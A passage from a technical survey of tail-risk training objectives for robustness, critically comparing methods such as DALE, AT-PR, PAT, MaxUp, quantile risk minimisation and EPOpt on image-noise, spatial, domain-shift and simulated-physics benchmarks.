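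The reply is strongest where there is no adversary, but the alternative there is plain noise training, which was faster and usually more accurate in PRBench. To justify the longer training, a developer would need an application where the rare random failures left after noise training are serious enough to matter, and evidence that CVaR training leaves fewer of them.

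## Methods that use attack gradients to find the tail

Random sampling almost never finds the perturbations an attacker would choose, so training on the worst of 20 random draws left networks with almost no resistance to strong attacks. Several groups still aimed to classify most perturbations correctly but used gradients to search for the harmful ones. Their networks resist attacks, but the most recent of these methods need many more gradient steps per image than ordinary adversarial training.

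### Sampling harmful perturbations

Adversarial distributional training, which Dong, Deng and colleagues proposed in 2020, lets the adversary choose a probability distribution s over the perturbation set instead of a single perturbation. The adversary maximises the average loss plus a bonus for entropy H(s), which measures how spread out s is:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_s\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim s}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)+\lambda H(s)\big\}\Big]$$

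If r is uniform, H(s) is a constant minus KL(s‖r), so the inner maximum is the tilted loss with t = 1/λ, plus a constant. The adversary's optimal distribution has density proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$. This distribution is intractable for a deep network, so the method uses gradients to search among simpler ones, such as those that perturb each pixel independently.

DALE (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) draws perturbations with a density proportional to their loss. The path sampling for L^q norms passes through the same distribution at s = 1. In the running example (eight losses of 0.1, one of 1.0 and one of 4.0), DALE would pick the perturbation with loss 4.0 69% of the time, and the average loss of its draws would be 2.94. It samples perturbations with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a gradient step towards higher loss and adds random noise. With enough small steps and the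 right amount of noise, the visited points follow the target distribution.

DALE also sets a limit on the average clean loss and gives clean images more weight whenever the loss exceeds it. Robey reports that loosening this limit lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under attack.

Training on exact draws from DALE's distribution would give little protection against attackers. If the largest loss in the perturbation set is a thousand times the mean loss, no region can become more than a thousand times as likely as it is under uniform noise. In the linear calculation for CIFAR-10, the perturbations that achieve half of the attacker's effect make up less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the pixel box, so exact sampling would practically never produce one. Networks trained with DALE do resist PGD, so DALE's short sampling runs probably behave like PGD with added noise.

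### AT-PR and the widest region of failures

The CVaR, EVaR and noise-training methods barely improve adversarial accuracy, and Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, proposed adapting adversarial training to random perturbations instead. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the tallest peak of the loss. Accuracy under noise depends on how many perturbations fail, so Zhao suggested looking for the widest peak:

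$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta,\ \mathrm{PR}(x+\delta,k)=0}k\Big]$$

Here k is the radius of a smaller region centred on the perturbed image x+δ, and the condition PR(x+δ, k) = 0 means every point in that region is a failure. The adversary looks for the largest such region, and training tries to shrink it. Zhao calls the problem analytically intractable and leaves an algorithm for solving it to later work.

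Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, supplied one, called AT-PR. For each training image it works as follows.

1. Run PGD from several random starting points, with varying step sizes and numbers of steps, and collect the adversarial examples.
2. From each example, search for the decision boundary to estimate how far the surrounding region of failures extends.
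3. Keep the example with the largest estimated radius and train on its cross-entropy loss.

The formula minimises the region's radius, whereas the algorithm lowers the loss at the region's centre, in the hope that correcting the centre also corrects the failures around it.

If the decision boundary is flat, the widest peak and the tallest peak are in the same place, because the radius around x+δ is the distance by which x+δ has crossed the boundary, and the worst-case perturbation crosses it by the most. AT-PR then reduces to ordinary adversarial training. The two can differ only where the boundary curves or the failures form several separate regions. The networks that Fawzi and colleagues measured had boundaries that behaved almost like planes.

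The radius is also a poor guide to the failure probability. A box half as wide as the perturbation set takes up 2⁻³⁰⁷² of it, or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, so random noise would almost never hit a failure region of that size. Conversely, a network could fail on 5% of noisy copies even if the failure region is too ragged to contain a large box.

PRBench tested AT-PR on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using five PGD runs per image. In the table, "all images" means that images misclassified when clean count as failures.

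| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | ProbAcc(0.01), correct images only | ProbAcc(0.01), all images | Noise accuracy at ±0.12, all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 94.90 | 89.4 | 66.4 | 3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 46.34 | 98.01 | 82.2 | 79.5 | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 98.24 | 84.8 | 82.4 | 160 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55 | 44.77 | 98.14 | 85.9 | 82.9 | 27 |

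AT-PR gains 2.5 points of clean accuracy over PGD training, loses 2.3 points under AutoAttack and takes about five times as long. Much of the extra time must come from the five attacks, which take 35 to 60 gradient steps per image instead of ten, before the boundary search begins. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a better trade-off between the three kinds of accuracy. This is fair compared with PGD training, but KL-PGD beats AT-PR in every column except ProbAcc over correct images, where it trails by 0.1 points. KL-PGD also takes a sixth of the time.

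In experiments with 38 models, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that AT-PR improved noise accuracy more than worst-case training did, with less harm to generalisation. In PRBench, AT-PR has only a tiny advantage on noise within the training range, with 99.68% noise accuracy on correctly classified images compared with 99.63% for PGD training. Its gap in noise accuracy between training and test images is 11.7 points, slightly more than the 11.4 for PGD training and well above the 7.3 for KL-PGD.

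The theoretical argument for better generalisation doesn't settle the matter either. Its error bound includes the total variation distance between random noise and the training perturbations, and it assumes that wide regions reduce this distance. But the distance is essentially 1 whenever training uses perturbations that random noise never produces, as both AT-PR and PGD training do. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing.

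### A lower bound that leads back to noise training

Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAT), which Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir published in September 2026, replaces the search for the widest region with a probabilistic model of attacks. It starts from two distributions over images u. The distance distribution has density proportional to $e^{-c_1\|u-x\|^2}$, so it is a Gaussian centred on the original image x. The victim distribution has density proportional to $e^{c_2L_\theta(u,y)}$, so it gives more weight to images on which the network has high loss. Multiplying the two densities and normalising gives the adversarial distribution, which gives the most weight to images that are close to x and have high loss.

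The idea is that attacks become harder when the distance and victim distributions overlap less. For a single image, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that the probability of a correct answer under the distance distribution satisfies

$$\mathrm{PR}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\log Z_{\mathrm{vic}}-H(p_{\mathrm{dis}})-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{vic}})}{\gamma_*}$$

where $Z_{\mathrm{vic}}$ is the normalising constant of the victim distribution and γ* is c₂ times the smallest loss of any misclassified image. Pushing the two distributions apart raises the KL term and appears to raise the guarantee.

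The bound becomes much simpler once the KL divergence is written out. The whole numerator equals c₂ times the mean loss under the distance distribution, and c₂ then cancels:

$$\mathrm{PR}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_{\mathrm{dis}}}\big[L_\theta(u,y)\big]}{\ell_{\min}}$$

Here $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss of any misclassified image. The bound is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large given its mean. A misclassified image has p_y of at most one half, so $\ell_{\min}$ is at least log 2, or 0.69. The running example has a mean loss of 0.58, so the bound guarantees a correct answer at least 16% of the time. The true figure is 90%. To raise the bound, a developer has to lower the mean loss under Gaussian noise, which noise training does directly.

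The $Z_{\mathrm{vic}}$ term cannot act as a global regulariser, because the KL divergence contains the same term with the opposite sign and the two cancel. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir argue that it does, by discouraging the network from moving its weaknesses to other parts of the image space.

#### Weights that undo the attack

PAT trains on images drawn from the adversarial distribution and gives those with higher losses less weight. In the exact version, the weight is proportional to $e^{-c_2L}$. The paper's Theorem 5 shows that, as the number of draws for one image grows, the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of the mean loss under the distance distribution, which is the gradient used in plain noise training. This happens because sampling from the adversarial distribution multiplies each perturbation's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{c_2L}$, and the weights cancel that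 factor. In the running example with $c_2 = 0.42$, the adversarial distribution would raise the probability of drawing the perturbation with loss 4.0 from 10% to 35%, and the weights would reduce its influence back to 10%.

In practice, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir draw only one perturbation per image and apply the weights across a batch of 256 different images. With the exact weights, an image with a loss of 10.1 would count 1.5% as much as one with a loss of 0.1, so training would nearly ignore the hard images. They call this weight collapse and avoid it by replacing c₂ in the weights with β = 0.001. The image with a loss of 10.1 then counts 99% as much as the one with a loss of 0.1, so the correction almost disappears.

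The paper's appendix shows that, if the sampler is exact, the modified method optimises the tilted loss over Gaussian noise with t = c₂ − β = 0.419, with slightly less weight on images that are easy to attack. The lower bound on noise accuracy still holds for every β between 0 and c₂, but it is tightest at β = c₂, where the objective is noise training. At t = 0.419 the tilted loss of the running example is 1.00, which is above 0.69, so the bound gives no guarantee.

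#### The sampler in practice

Given the paper's settings, the training images are unlikely to come from the adversarial distribution. With c₁ = 0.3 and pixel values between 0 and 1, moving a pixel across its entire range lowers the density of the distance distribution by only 26%. Exact draws would therefore look like static, and a network trained on them could hardly have reached the reported 82% clean accuracy.

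The algorithm avoids this because it adds far too little noise to be sampling from that distribution. Its step size is 0.3, for which Langevin dynamics needs noise with a standard deviation of √0.6, or 0.77, at each step. The reported value is 0.001. At this noise level, the procedure is essentially gradient descent on $c_1\|\delta\|^2-c_2L_\theta(x+\delta,y)$. Each of its 100 steps removes 18% of the remaining distance between the random starting image and x, so little of the start survives. It settles where the two gradients balance:

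$$2c_1\delta=c_2\nabla_xL_\theta(x+\delta,y),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta=0.7\,\nabla_xL_\theta(x+\delta,y)$$

The leftover noise is about a third of a pixel step (1/255). PAT as run is therefore adversarial training with a penalty on perturbation size, similar in form to the attacks of Carlini and Wagner. In the tilted loss, the effective t is about 250,000 instead of 0.419.

This would explain why the networks resist attacks, which they would not do if trained on a mildly tilted average. It may also explain why they are less robust than PGD-trained networks, because the perturbations shrink as training reduces the network's gradients, whereas PGD uses a fixed budget.

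### What the experiments on PAT measured

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, PAT reached 82.4% clean accuracy, compared with 82.0% for PGD training. The noise tests used perturbation scales from 0.1 to 0.2, the larger of which is more than six times the usual attack budget of 8/255. PAT's noise accuracy was 0.3 points higher than PGD training's at a scale of 0.1 and 3.6 points higher at 0.2 (80.6% versus 77.0%). These noise accuracies cover only images that the network classifies correctly when clean. Over all images, PAT's lead at 0.2 is 3.3 points.

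The PAT network had lower adversarial accuracy than the PGD-trained network, 32.5% against 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir describe this 13.3-point drop as a nominal decrease. Under C&W the drop was 14.4 points. They did not run AutoAttack.

They also trained a version of PAT without the weights, which separates the effect of the weights from that of the attack. The table gives noise accuracy at a scale of 0.2. WideResNet-50-2 is larger than ResNet-18.

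| Dataset and network | PGD training | PAT without weights | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-50-2 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.9 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-50-2 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 67.1 |

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir describe the weights as essential. On the larger network the weights seem to add about three points, but at β = 0.001 they change the relative importance of two images by only about 1% even when the losses differ by 10. A change that small is unlikely to explain the gain, which more plausibly comes from random variation between training runs. The paper does not report that variation.

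Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. They added the same kind of weight to training with the one-step FGSM attack on CIFAR-10 with the larger network. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0.0% to 42.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.6% to 76.5%. FGSM training is known to collapse suddenly in some runs, leaving the network with no robustness to PGD. This probably happened in the run without weights but not in the run with them.

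The gains from the attack itself are larger on CIFAR-100, where PAT beats PGD training by 12.9 points with the ResNet-18. But TRADES comes within 3.5 points of PAT there and keeps 26.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with 17.5% for PAT.

#### AT-PR in two papers

The PAT paper includes AT-PR as a baseline and reports worse results for it than PRBench does. Both sets of results are for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and the noise row again covers only images that the network classifies correctly before noise is added.

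| Measure | PRBench, PGD training | PRBench, AT-PR | PAT paper, PGD training | PAT paper, AT-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.8 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| 20-step PGD | 49.5 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 40.6 |
| C&W | 49.2 | 47.4 | 44.9 | 39.2 |
| Noise accuracy at 0.12 | 94.9 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

AT-PR gains clean accuracy over PGD training in PRBench but loses it in the PAT paper, in all four combinations of dataset and network. The set-ups differ; for instance, weight decay was seven times higher in PRBench. The main attraction of AT-PR, its smaller loss of clean accuracy, therefore seems to depend on training details.

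#### The missing baseline

The PAT paper's theory leads to noise training, but the paper doesn't include it among the seven training methods it compares with PAT. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir mention earlier work on noise training and note that this method gives near-zero worst-case robustness. That is a good reason to avoid it when defending against attackers, but not when testing on random noise.

Older results suggest that noise training would have been a strong competitor to PAT, which classified 66.5% of all test images correctly at a scale of 0.2. The PAT paper doesn't make clear what this scale measures. If it means uniform noise within ±0.2, the standard deviation is 0.115, and the noise-trained networks of Ford and colleagues kept 77.5% accuracy under stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If it is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise, their results at 0.15 and 0.25 suggest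 roughly 70% for noise training. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough.

PAT is also expensive. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes on one GPU, so the 100 epochs took nearly twelve hours.

### Does noise robustness come free with adversarial training?

The results for AT-PR and PAT are relevant to the hypothesis in PRBench that strong adversarial training leaves little need for separate methods aimed at random noise. Zhang and colleagues count AT-PR as support because it targets random noise but gets its results from adversarial training. Zhao, who co-wrote PRBench, also co-wrote the AT-PR and PAT papers and the guide that proposed the widest-peak objective, so the doubt about such methods comes partly from someone who designs them.

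Part of the hypothesis is true by definition, because if no perturbation in Δ fools the network on an image, random perturbations from Δ cannot fool it either. For the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in PRBench, this covers at most the 46% of test images that survive AutoAttack, yet 82% pass at a 1% tolerance. The linear calculation accounts for the other passing images, since an image can pass with a margin of only about 2.4% of the attacker's full effect.

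The PGD-trained network's robustness comes with lower accuracy than noise training on noise of the size used in noise training, but the comparison changes as the noise grows. The table gives PRBench's accuracy on all CIFAR-10 test images under Gaussian noise confined to a pixel box, for the PGD-trained network and for a network trained on this noise within ±8/255.

| Range of Gaussian test noise | Trained on Gaussian noise | Adversarial (PGD) |
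|---|---|---|
| ±8/255 (0.031) | 92.6 | 83.4 |
| ±0.08 | 86.1 | 81.1 |
| ±0.10 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| ±0.12 | 65.8 | 76.7 |

Adversarial training does better than training on noise once the noise range is about three times as wide as in training. When the size of the noise is known, training on that noise still does better. Ford and colleagues measured 90.4% at a standard deviation of 0.075, well above any result for adversarial training in PRBench at ±0.12, which is slightly weaker noise.

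The hypothesis therefore seems right about AT-PR and PAT. KL-PGD gives about the same noise accuracy with much less computation for users who need resistance to attacks, and noise training works better for those who face only noise. But PRBench classes noise training as a method aimed at random perturbations, so the hypothesis as worded would also rule out the method with the best results on noise of known size.

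A dedicated method could still be worthwhile for a developer who needs both some resistance to attacks and accuracy under noise several times larger than the attack budget. PAT is the closest attempt so far. To show that it is worthwhile, PAT would have to beat KL-PGD, which its paper leaves out, by more than the variation between repeated training runs.

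## Tail objectives over natural variation

Pixel noise has thousands of independent dimensions, which is why a 1% tolerance is a weak requirement for a network. Many real changes, such as a tilted camera or a robot heavier than its designers assumed, have only a few dimensions. Tail objectives also apply to distributions over such changes, and in several of these settings they outperform training on the average loss.

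### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Each transformation has only three parameters, so an attacker can try a grid of 775 combinations. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classified 92.6% of clean images correctly, and 60.9% after one random transformation. It classified only 20.1% of images correctly under all of ten random transformations, and 2.8% under every transformation in the grid.

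Gradient attacks work poorly over rotations and shifts. Projected gradient descent on the rotation angle and the two shifts left accuracy at 62.7% after 200 steps, slightly higher than a single random transformation did. The loss has many low peaks and flat stretches in these three dimensions, and the attack gets stuck on them.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every transformation on the grid.

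| Dataset | Training | Clean | One random transformation | Whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (PGD on pixels) | 80.21 | 58.33 | 6.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random transformations | 90.02 | 90.92 | 58.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of 10 | 91.34 | 92.35 | 69.17 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet | Random transformations | 65.96 | 68.60 | 32.90 |
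| ImageNet | Worst of 10 | 76.14 | 73.19 | 52.76 |

Worst-of-10 training beats training on random transformations in every column, whereas CVaR training on pixel noise nearly always did worse than plain noise training in PRBench. The number of perturbation dimensions probably explains much of the difference. If a linear score depended equally on the angle and the two shifts, a classifier would need a margin of 74% of the worst-case change to pass at a 1% tolerance, compared with 2.4% for pixel noise on CIFAR-10. Ten draws also often include a failure, because a significant fraction of images fail on a fifth or more of the grid.

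The ImageNet comparison may overstate the tail method's advantage because the baseline looks weak. Training on random transformations lowered clean accuracy by ten points, which is a large loss for ordinary augmentation, and the network did worse on untouched images than on transformed ones.

Narrow failures remain after worst-of-10 training, and the angles that fool a network do not form one continuous range. For 22% of the CIFAR-10 test set, the network classifies the original image correctly but a grid search finds a transformation that it misclassifies. Engstrom and colleagues reduced these failures further by classifying several random transformations of each test image and taking the most common label. Worst-of-10 training combined with this voting reached 82% accuracy over the grid on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

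### The worst of several augmentations

*MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to the augmentations that developers already use to improve clean accuracy, such as masking part of an image or pasting in a patch of another. The method draws m augmented copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-100, accuracy improved from 73.6% to 75.3% for a ResNet-110 at m = 4, and from 81.6% to 82.5% for a WideResNet-28-10 at m = 10. On ImageNet, fine-tuning pretrained networks with MaxUp for another 5 to 20 epochs improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points, though the extra training may explain part of the gain.

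A mild tail worked best. At m = 20, the ResNet-110 dropped back to 74.4%, while the larger network stayed at 82.4%. *Data Augmentation for Meta-Learning* (2020) later extended the method to networks that learn new tasks from a few examples by training on the augmented task with the highest loss.

Gong and colleagues explain the benefit with small Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, for which

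$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le m}L_\theta(x+\delta_i,y)\Big]\approx L_\theta(x,y)+\sigma\,e_m\,\|\nabla_xL_\theta(x,y)\|_2$$

Here $e_m$ is the expected maximum of m standard normal draws, 1.03 for m = 4 and 1.54 for m = 10. Training on the maximum therefore penalises a steep loss around the image. In the average loss, the gradient term cancels because steps that raise the loss are as likely as steps that lower it, leaving only terms of order σ². Those terms sum the curvature over every pixel, so they need not be small for images. The formula assumes small changes, so it does not cover masked or pasted patches.

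With Gaussian noise, the method also produced networks that provably resist attack. Gong and colleagues used randomised smoothing (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which adds strong noise to an input many times and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability p, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the vote. On CIFAR-10, 27% of test images were provably classified correctly under any perturbation of Euclidean length up to 1.75, compared with 12% for training on the average loss under Gaussian noise and 25% for a version that uses PGD. Each figure is the best result among many networks, with the network chosen separately for each length.

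The ±8/255 box fits inside that radius, so the 27% also holds for attacks within the box. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in PRBench kept 46% under AutoAttack, but without a proof.

### Environments instead of perturbations

The tail can also run over whole datasets. A network that recognises animals in photographs from remote cameras will meet cameras it was not trained on, and some of them will be much harder than others. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat each camera as a random draw from a distribution over environments. They use the quantile objective with environments in place of perturbations, so they minimise the level of average loss that at most a share ρ of environments exceed. They minimise the quantile itself, without CVaR as a surrogate. To do so they smooth the distribution of losses by replacing the loss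 $R_i$ of each of the m training environments with a normal curve of width h, and solve

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Phi\Big(\frac{t-R_i}{h}\Big)=1-\rho$$

for t, the estimated quantile. Suppose ten environments have the losses of the running example (eight of 0.1, one of 1.0 and one of 4.0). A standard rule sets h to 1.06 times the standard deviation of the losses times $m^{-1/5}$, which is 0.83 here. At ρ = 0.01 the estimate is about 5.1, higher than any loss in the data. The smoothing therefore reaches further into the tail than an empirical CVaR does, but that reach comes from the assumed normal curves.

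On iWildCam, a dataset with 243 training cameras, 48 test cameras and 182 species, the losses on the test cameras were as follows.

| Training | Mean over cameras | Level exceeded by 10% of cameras | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.25 | 1.05 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
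| Quantile, ρ = 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training at ρ = 0.1 gave the lowest 10% level, and training at ρ = 0.01 gave the lowest worst case. The mean was also better than with average training, which targets it directly. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample and that the test cameras may be harder than the training cameras. The sample is also small for judging a tail. Even if a classifier met its target on all 48 cameras, as many as 6% of all cameras could still miss it, at 95% confidence.

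The molecule dataset OGB-MolPCBA has many environments (43,793 for testing) but only 3.6 molecules in each on average. Quantile training at ρ = 0.01 cut the worst loss from 16.0 to 7.2, but it lowered the loss that 1% of environments exceed only from 0.49 to 0.46, and the mean rose from 0.051 to 0.053. With so few molecules, an environment's loss mostly reflects whether it contains a hard molecule, so taking the tail over environments is close to taking it over training examples.

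The five image datasets have only four or six environments each, too few to measure a tail. The tail objective's average accuracy on new environments was 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for training on the average loss and 64.6% for the best competing method.

The largest gain came on ColoredMNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its class 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Shape predicts the class 75% of the time in all three. Average training reached 27.9% accuracy in the test environment, and training on the worse of the two training environments reached 29.0%, because colour predicts the class better than shape in both of those. Quantile training with very small ρ reached 71.4% when it started from an ordinarily trained network, but only 53.4% from a random start. A network given no colour information reached 72.1%.

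The gain comes from the smoothing. If a single normal distribution replaces the normal curves, the estimated quantile is the mean loss plus z times the standard deviation of the losses across environments, where z is the normal quantile for ρ. As ρ shrinks, z grows without limit and the classifier must have nearly the same loss in every environment, so it cannot rely on colour. The tolerance gives no guarantee here, because a 10% environment is not a plausible draw from a distribution that produced 80% and 90%.

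### Simulated physics

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses an action in each state and collects rewards, whose sum is the return. Developers often train robot policies in a simulator, where the friction and masses will differ from those of the real machine. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) randomized the simulator's physics and trained the policy on the share of runs with the lowest returns. Its main test was a simulated one-legged hopper with random torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia.

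1. Draw 240 physics settings and run the current policy once in each.
2. Keep the runs whose returns fall in the lowest share ρ, which is 24 runs at ρ = 0.1.
3. Update the policy with those runs alone, using a standard policy-gradient method.

They trained with ρ = 1 for the first 100 steps, because a small ρ from the start made learning unstable. Discarding the good runs early on removes examples of successful hopping that the policy could learn from. The table gives the finished policies' returns over a grid of physics settings. A return above about 2,500 means the hopper moved forward for the whole run without falling.

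| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average physics | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Random physics, ρ = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Random physics, ρ = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Random physics, ρ = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Random physics, ρ = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Randomising the physics nearly doubled the mean return. Training on the worst 10% then more than doubled the 10th percentile but lowered the mean by 5%. Returns fell below 2,500 in more than a quarter of settings at ρ = 1, compared with fewer than 10% at ρ = 0.1. This is the intended trade-off of tail training, and the conditions favoured it, since four quantities varied, failures were frequent and there were enough draws to fill the tail. But each setting gets a single run, so the worst 10% includes unlucky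 starts as well as difficult physics.

### A budget for things going wrong

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, explained why CVaR should help when a simulator is inaccurate. They consider an adversary who multiplies the probability of each transition from one state to the next by a factor $\delta_t$, with a limit on the product of the factors along any run. For a total cost C, they state that

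$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(C)=\max_{\delta_1\cdots\delta_T\,\le\,1/\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta}[C]$$

where the expectation uses the altered probabilities. This is CVaR's cap on reweighting, spread over time. Suppose a robot takes three steps and slips with probability 10% on each. At ρ = 0.05 the adversary's budget is 20. Making the first slip certain uses a factor of 10, which leaves a factor of 2 for the rest. Three slips in a row, which happen once in 1,000 runs, can therefore become no more common than once in 50.

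The equality needs an adversary who remembers the whole run, although Chow and colleagues write the factors as depending only on the previous state. Take three fair coin flips, let the cost be the number of heads, and set ρ = 0.5. The worst half consists of the four sequences with at least two heads. To produce only these, the adversary must force the third flip to be heads after tails-heads but leave it fair after heads-heads. An adversary who sees only the second flip can't do this, because that flip is heads in both cases.

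Chow and colleagues also used this idea to build a planning algorithm in which the tolerance changes during a run. After the first slip in the example, the remaining steps have a tolerance of 0.5 instead of 0.05. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample to their claim that the algorithm finds the best policy for every tolerance at once. The recursion gives the correct CVaR of a fixed policy, but it can choose a suboptimal policy. It lets the policy pick its actions after the adversary has divided the budget, whereas a real policy has to commit first, so the algorithm can overestimate what a policy will achieve.

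In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) then constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting tolerance. They recommend training a separate policy for each tolerance of interest. EPOpt already does this and does not use the faulty recursion.

#### Generating the bad runs

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses the equivalence without randomising the physics. Its method, AD-RRL, trains a diffusion model to generate whole runs of the current policy by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, AD-RRL shifts the result in the direction that lowers the predicted return. The policy then trains on the generated runs.

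They set the size of the shifts so that, according to their proof, no run becomes more than 1/ρ times as likely as before. But a shifted normal distribution cannot meet this cap everywhere, because the ratio of the new density to the old grows without limit in the direction of the shift. Their setting does fix the KL divergence of the whole generating process at log(1/ρ), the limit that defines EVaR, so the method is better described as training on an approximation to EVaR.

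Foffano and colleagues trained policies on five simulated control tasks with fixed physics, then changed quantities such as mass, friction and gravity for testing. Under most changes, AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods, including policies trained on random physics. It also did well when the physics was unchanged. On a simulated two-legged walker its return was 4,358, compared with 3,489 for the same kind of generator without the adversarial shifts and 2,164 for an earlier method that limits CVaR during training. The standard errors of the two other methods are around 500, so the gap to the plain generator is weak evidence of an improvement at best.

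### When the distribution is wrong

The CVaR guarantee still holds under some error in the training distribution. If no physics setting is more than 1/ρ times as common in reality as in training, the average return in reality is at least the CVaR at level ρ of the return in training. In EPOpt, the hopper's torso mass follows a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, truncated to between 3 and 9. If the real distribution were centred on 7.5 instead, no mass would be more than about five times as common as in training, so ρ = 0.1 would cover the error.

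This guarantee applies to a fleet of robots as a whole. Each robot has one mass, and under a continuous distribution any exact mass has probability zero, so no finite multiplier on the probabilities extends the guarantee to that robot. A policy trained on the tail may still work well on it, but only because similar masses need similar actions.

CVaR training does not protect against events missing from the training distribution either. Godbout and Durand point out that CVaR's adversary only multiplies probabilities, so an event with probability zero stays at zero. A simulator without ice will never produce an icy floor, however small the tolerance. This may be why AD-RRL degraded under the most extreme changes in some tasks. Foffano and colleagues suggest that their generator produces difficult runs that are still plausible under the training physics.

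Small mismatches between training and test perturbations also matter. Rotating an image leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. Accuracy dropped significantly when they trained on black corners and tested on corners filled by mirroring the image, or the reverse. Choosing one of the two fills at random for each training image brought accuracy back to roughly the better of the two.

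Robustness to one kind of change also transfers poorly to others. On CIFAR-10, PGD training on pixels barely improved accuracy on the grid of rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it reduced that accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. A pixel box of ±8/255 contains almost no rotated images, so changing the tolerance within the box would not help.

Varying some physical quantities in training can sometimes make a policy robust to changes in another that was held fixed. Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 and varied only three other quantities, and the policy still handled a broad range of masses, though not as well as one trained on varying mass. They also tried correcting the training distribution after deployment. Starting from a distribution centred far from the target's mass and friction, they ran the policy on the target and gave more weight to the settings that best predicted the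 observed motion. After five runs on the target the policy did not fall, and after eleven it performed well, whereas training directly on the target would have taken more than 20,000 runs. The target was another simulation whose physics had the same form as the training physics, which may not be true of a real machine.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) learns natural variation in images from data. It trains a generative model to turn, say, a clear scene into a snowy one, and then trains the classifier on hard examples that the model produces. On subsets of ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added weather, blur and similar corruptions, accuracy was up to 30 points higher than the baselines. The method needs unlabelled images of the relevant conditions, so the developer has to know in advance which conditions to collect images of.

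Eastwood and colleagues recommend improving the sample of environments. To build a medical classifier for American hospitals, a developer would select 100 hospitals at random, label data from each, and train at the desired tolerance. The tolerance then approximates the share of hospitals where the system will do worse than promised. They acknowledge that such independent sampling is rare in practice. A sample of 100 hospitals is also too small to verify very small tolerances, because showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of hospitals fail would take about 300 hospitals with no failures.
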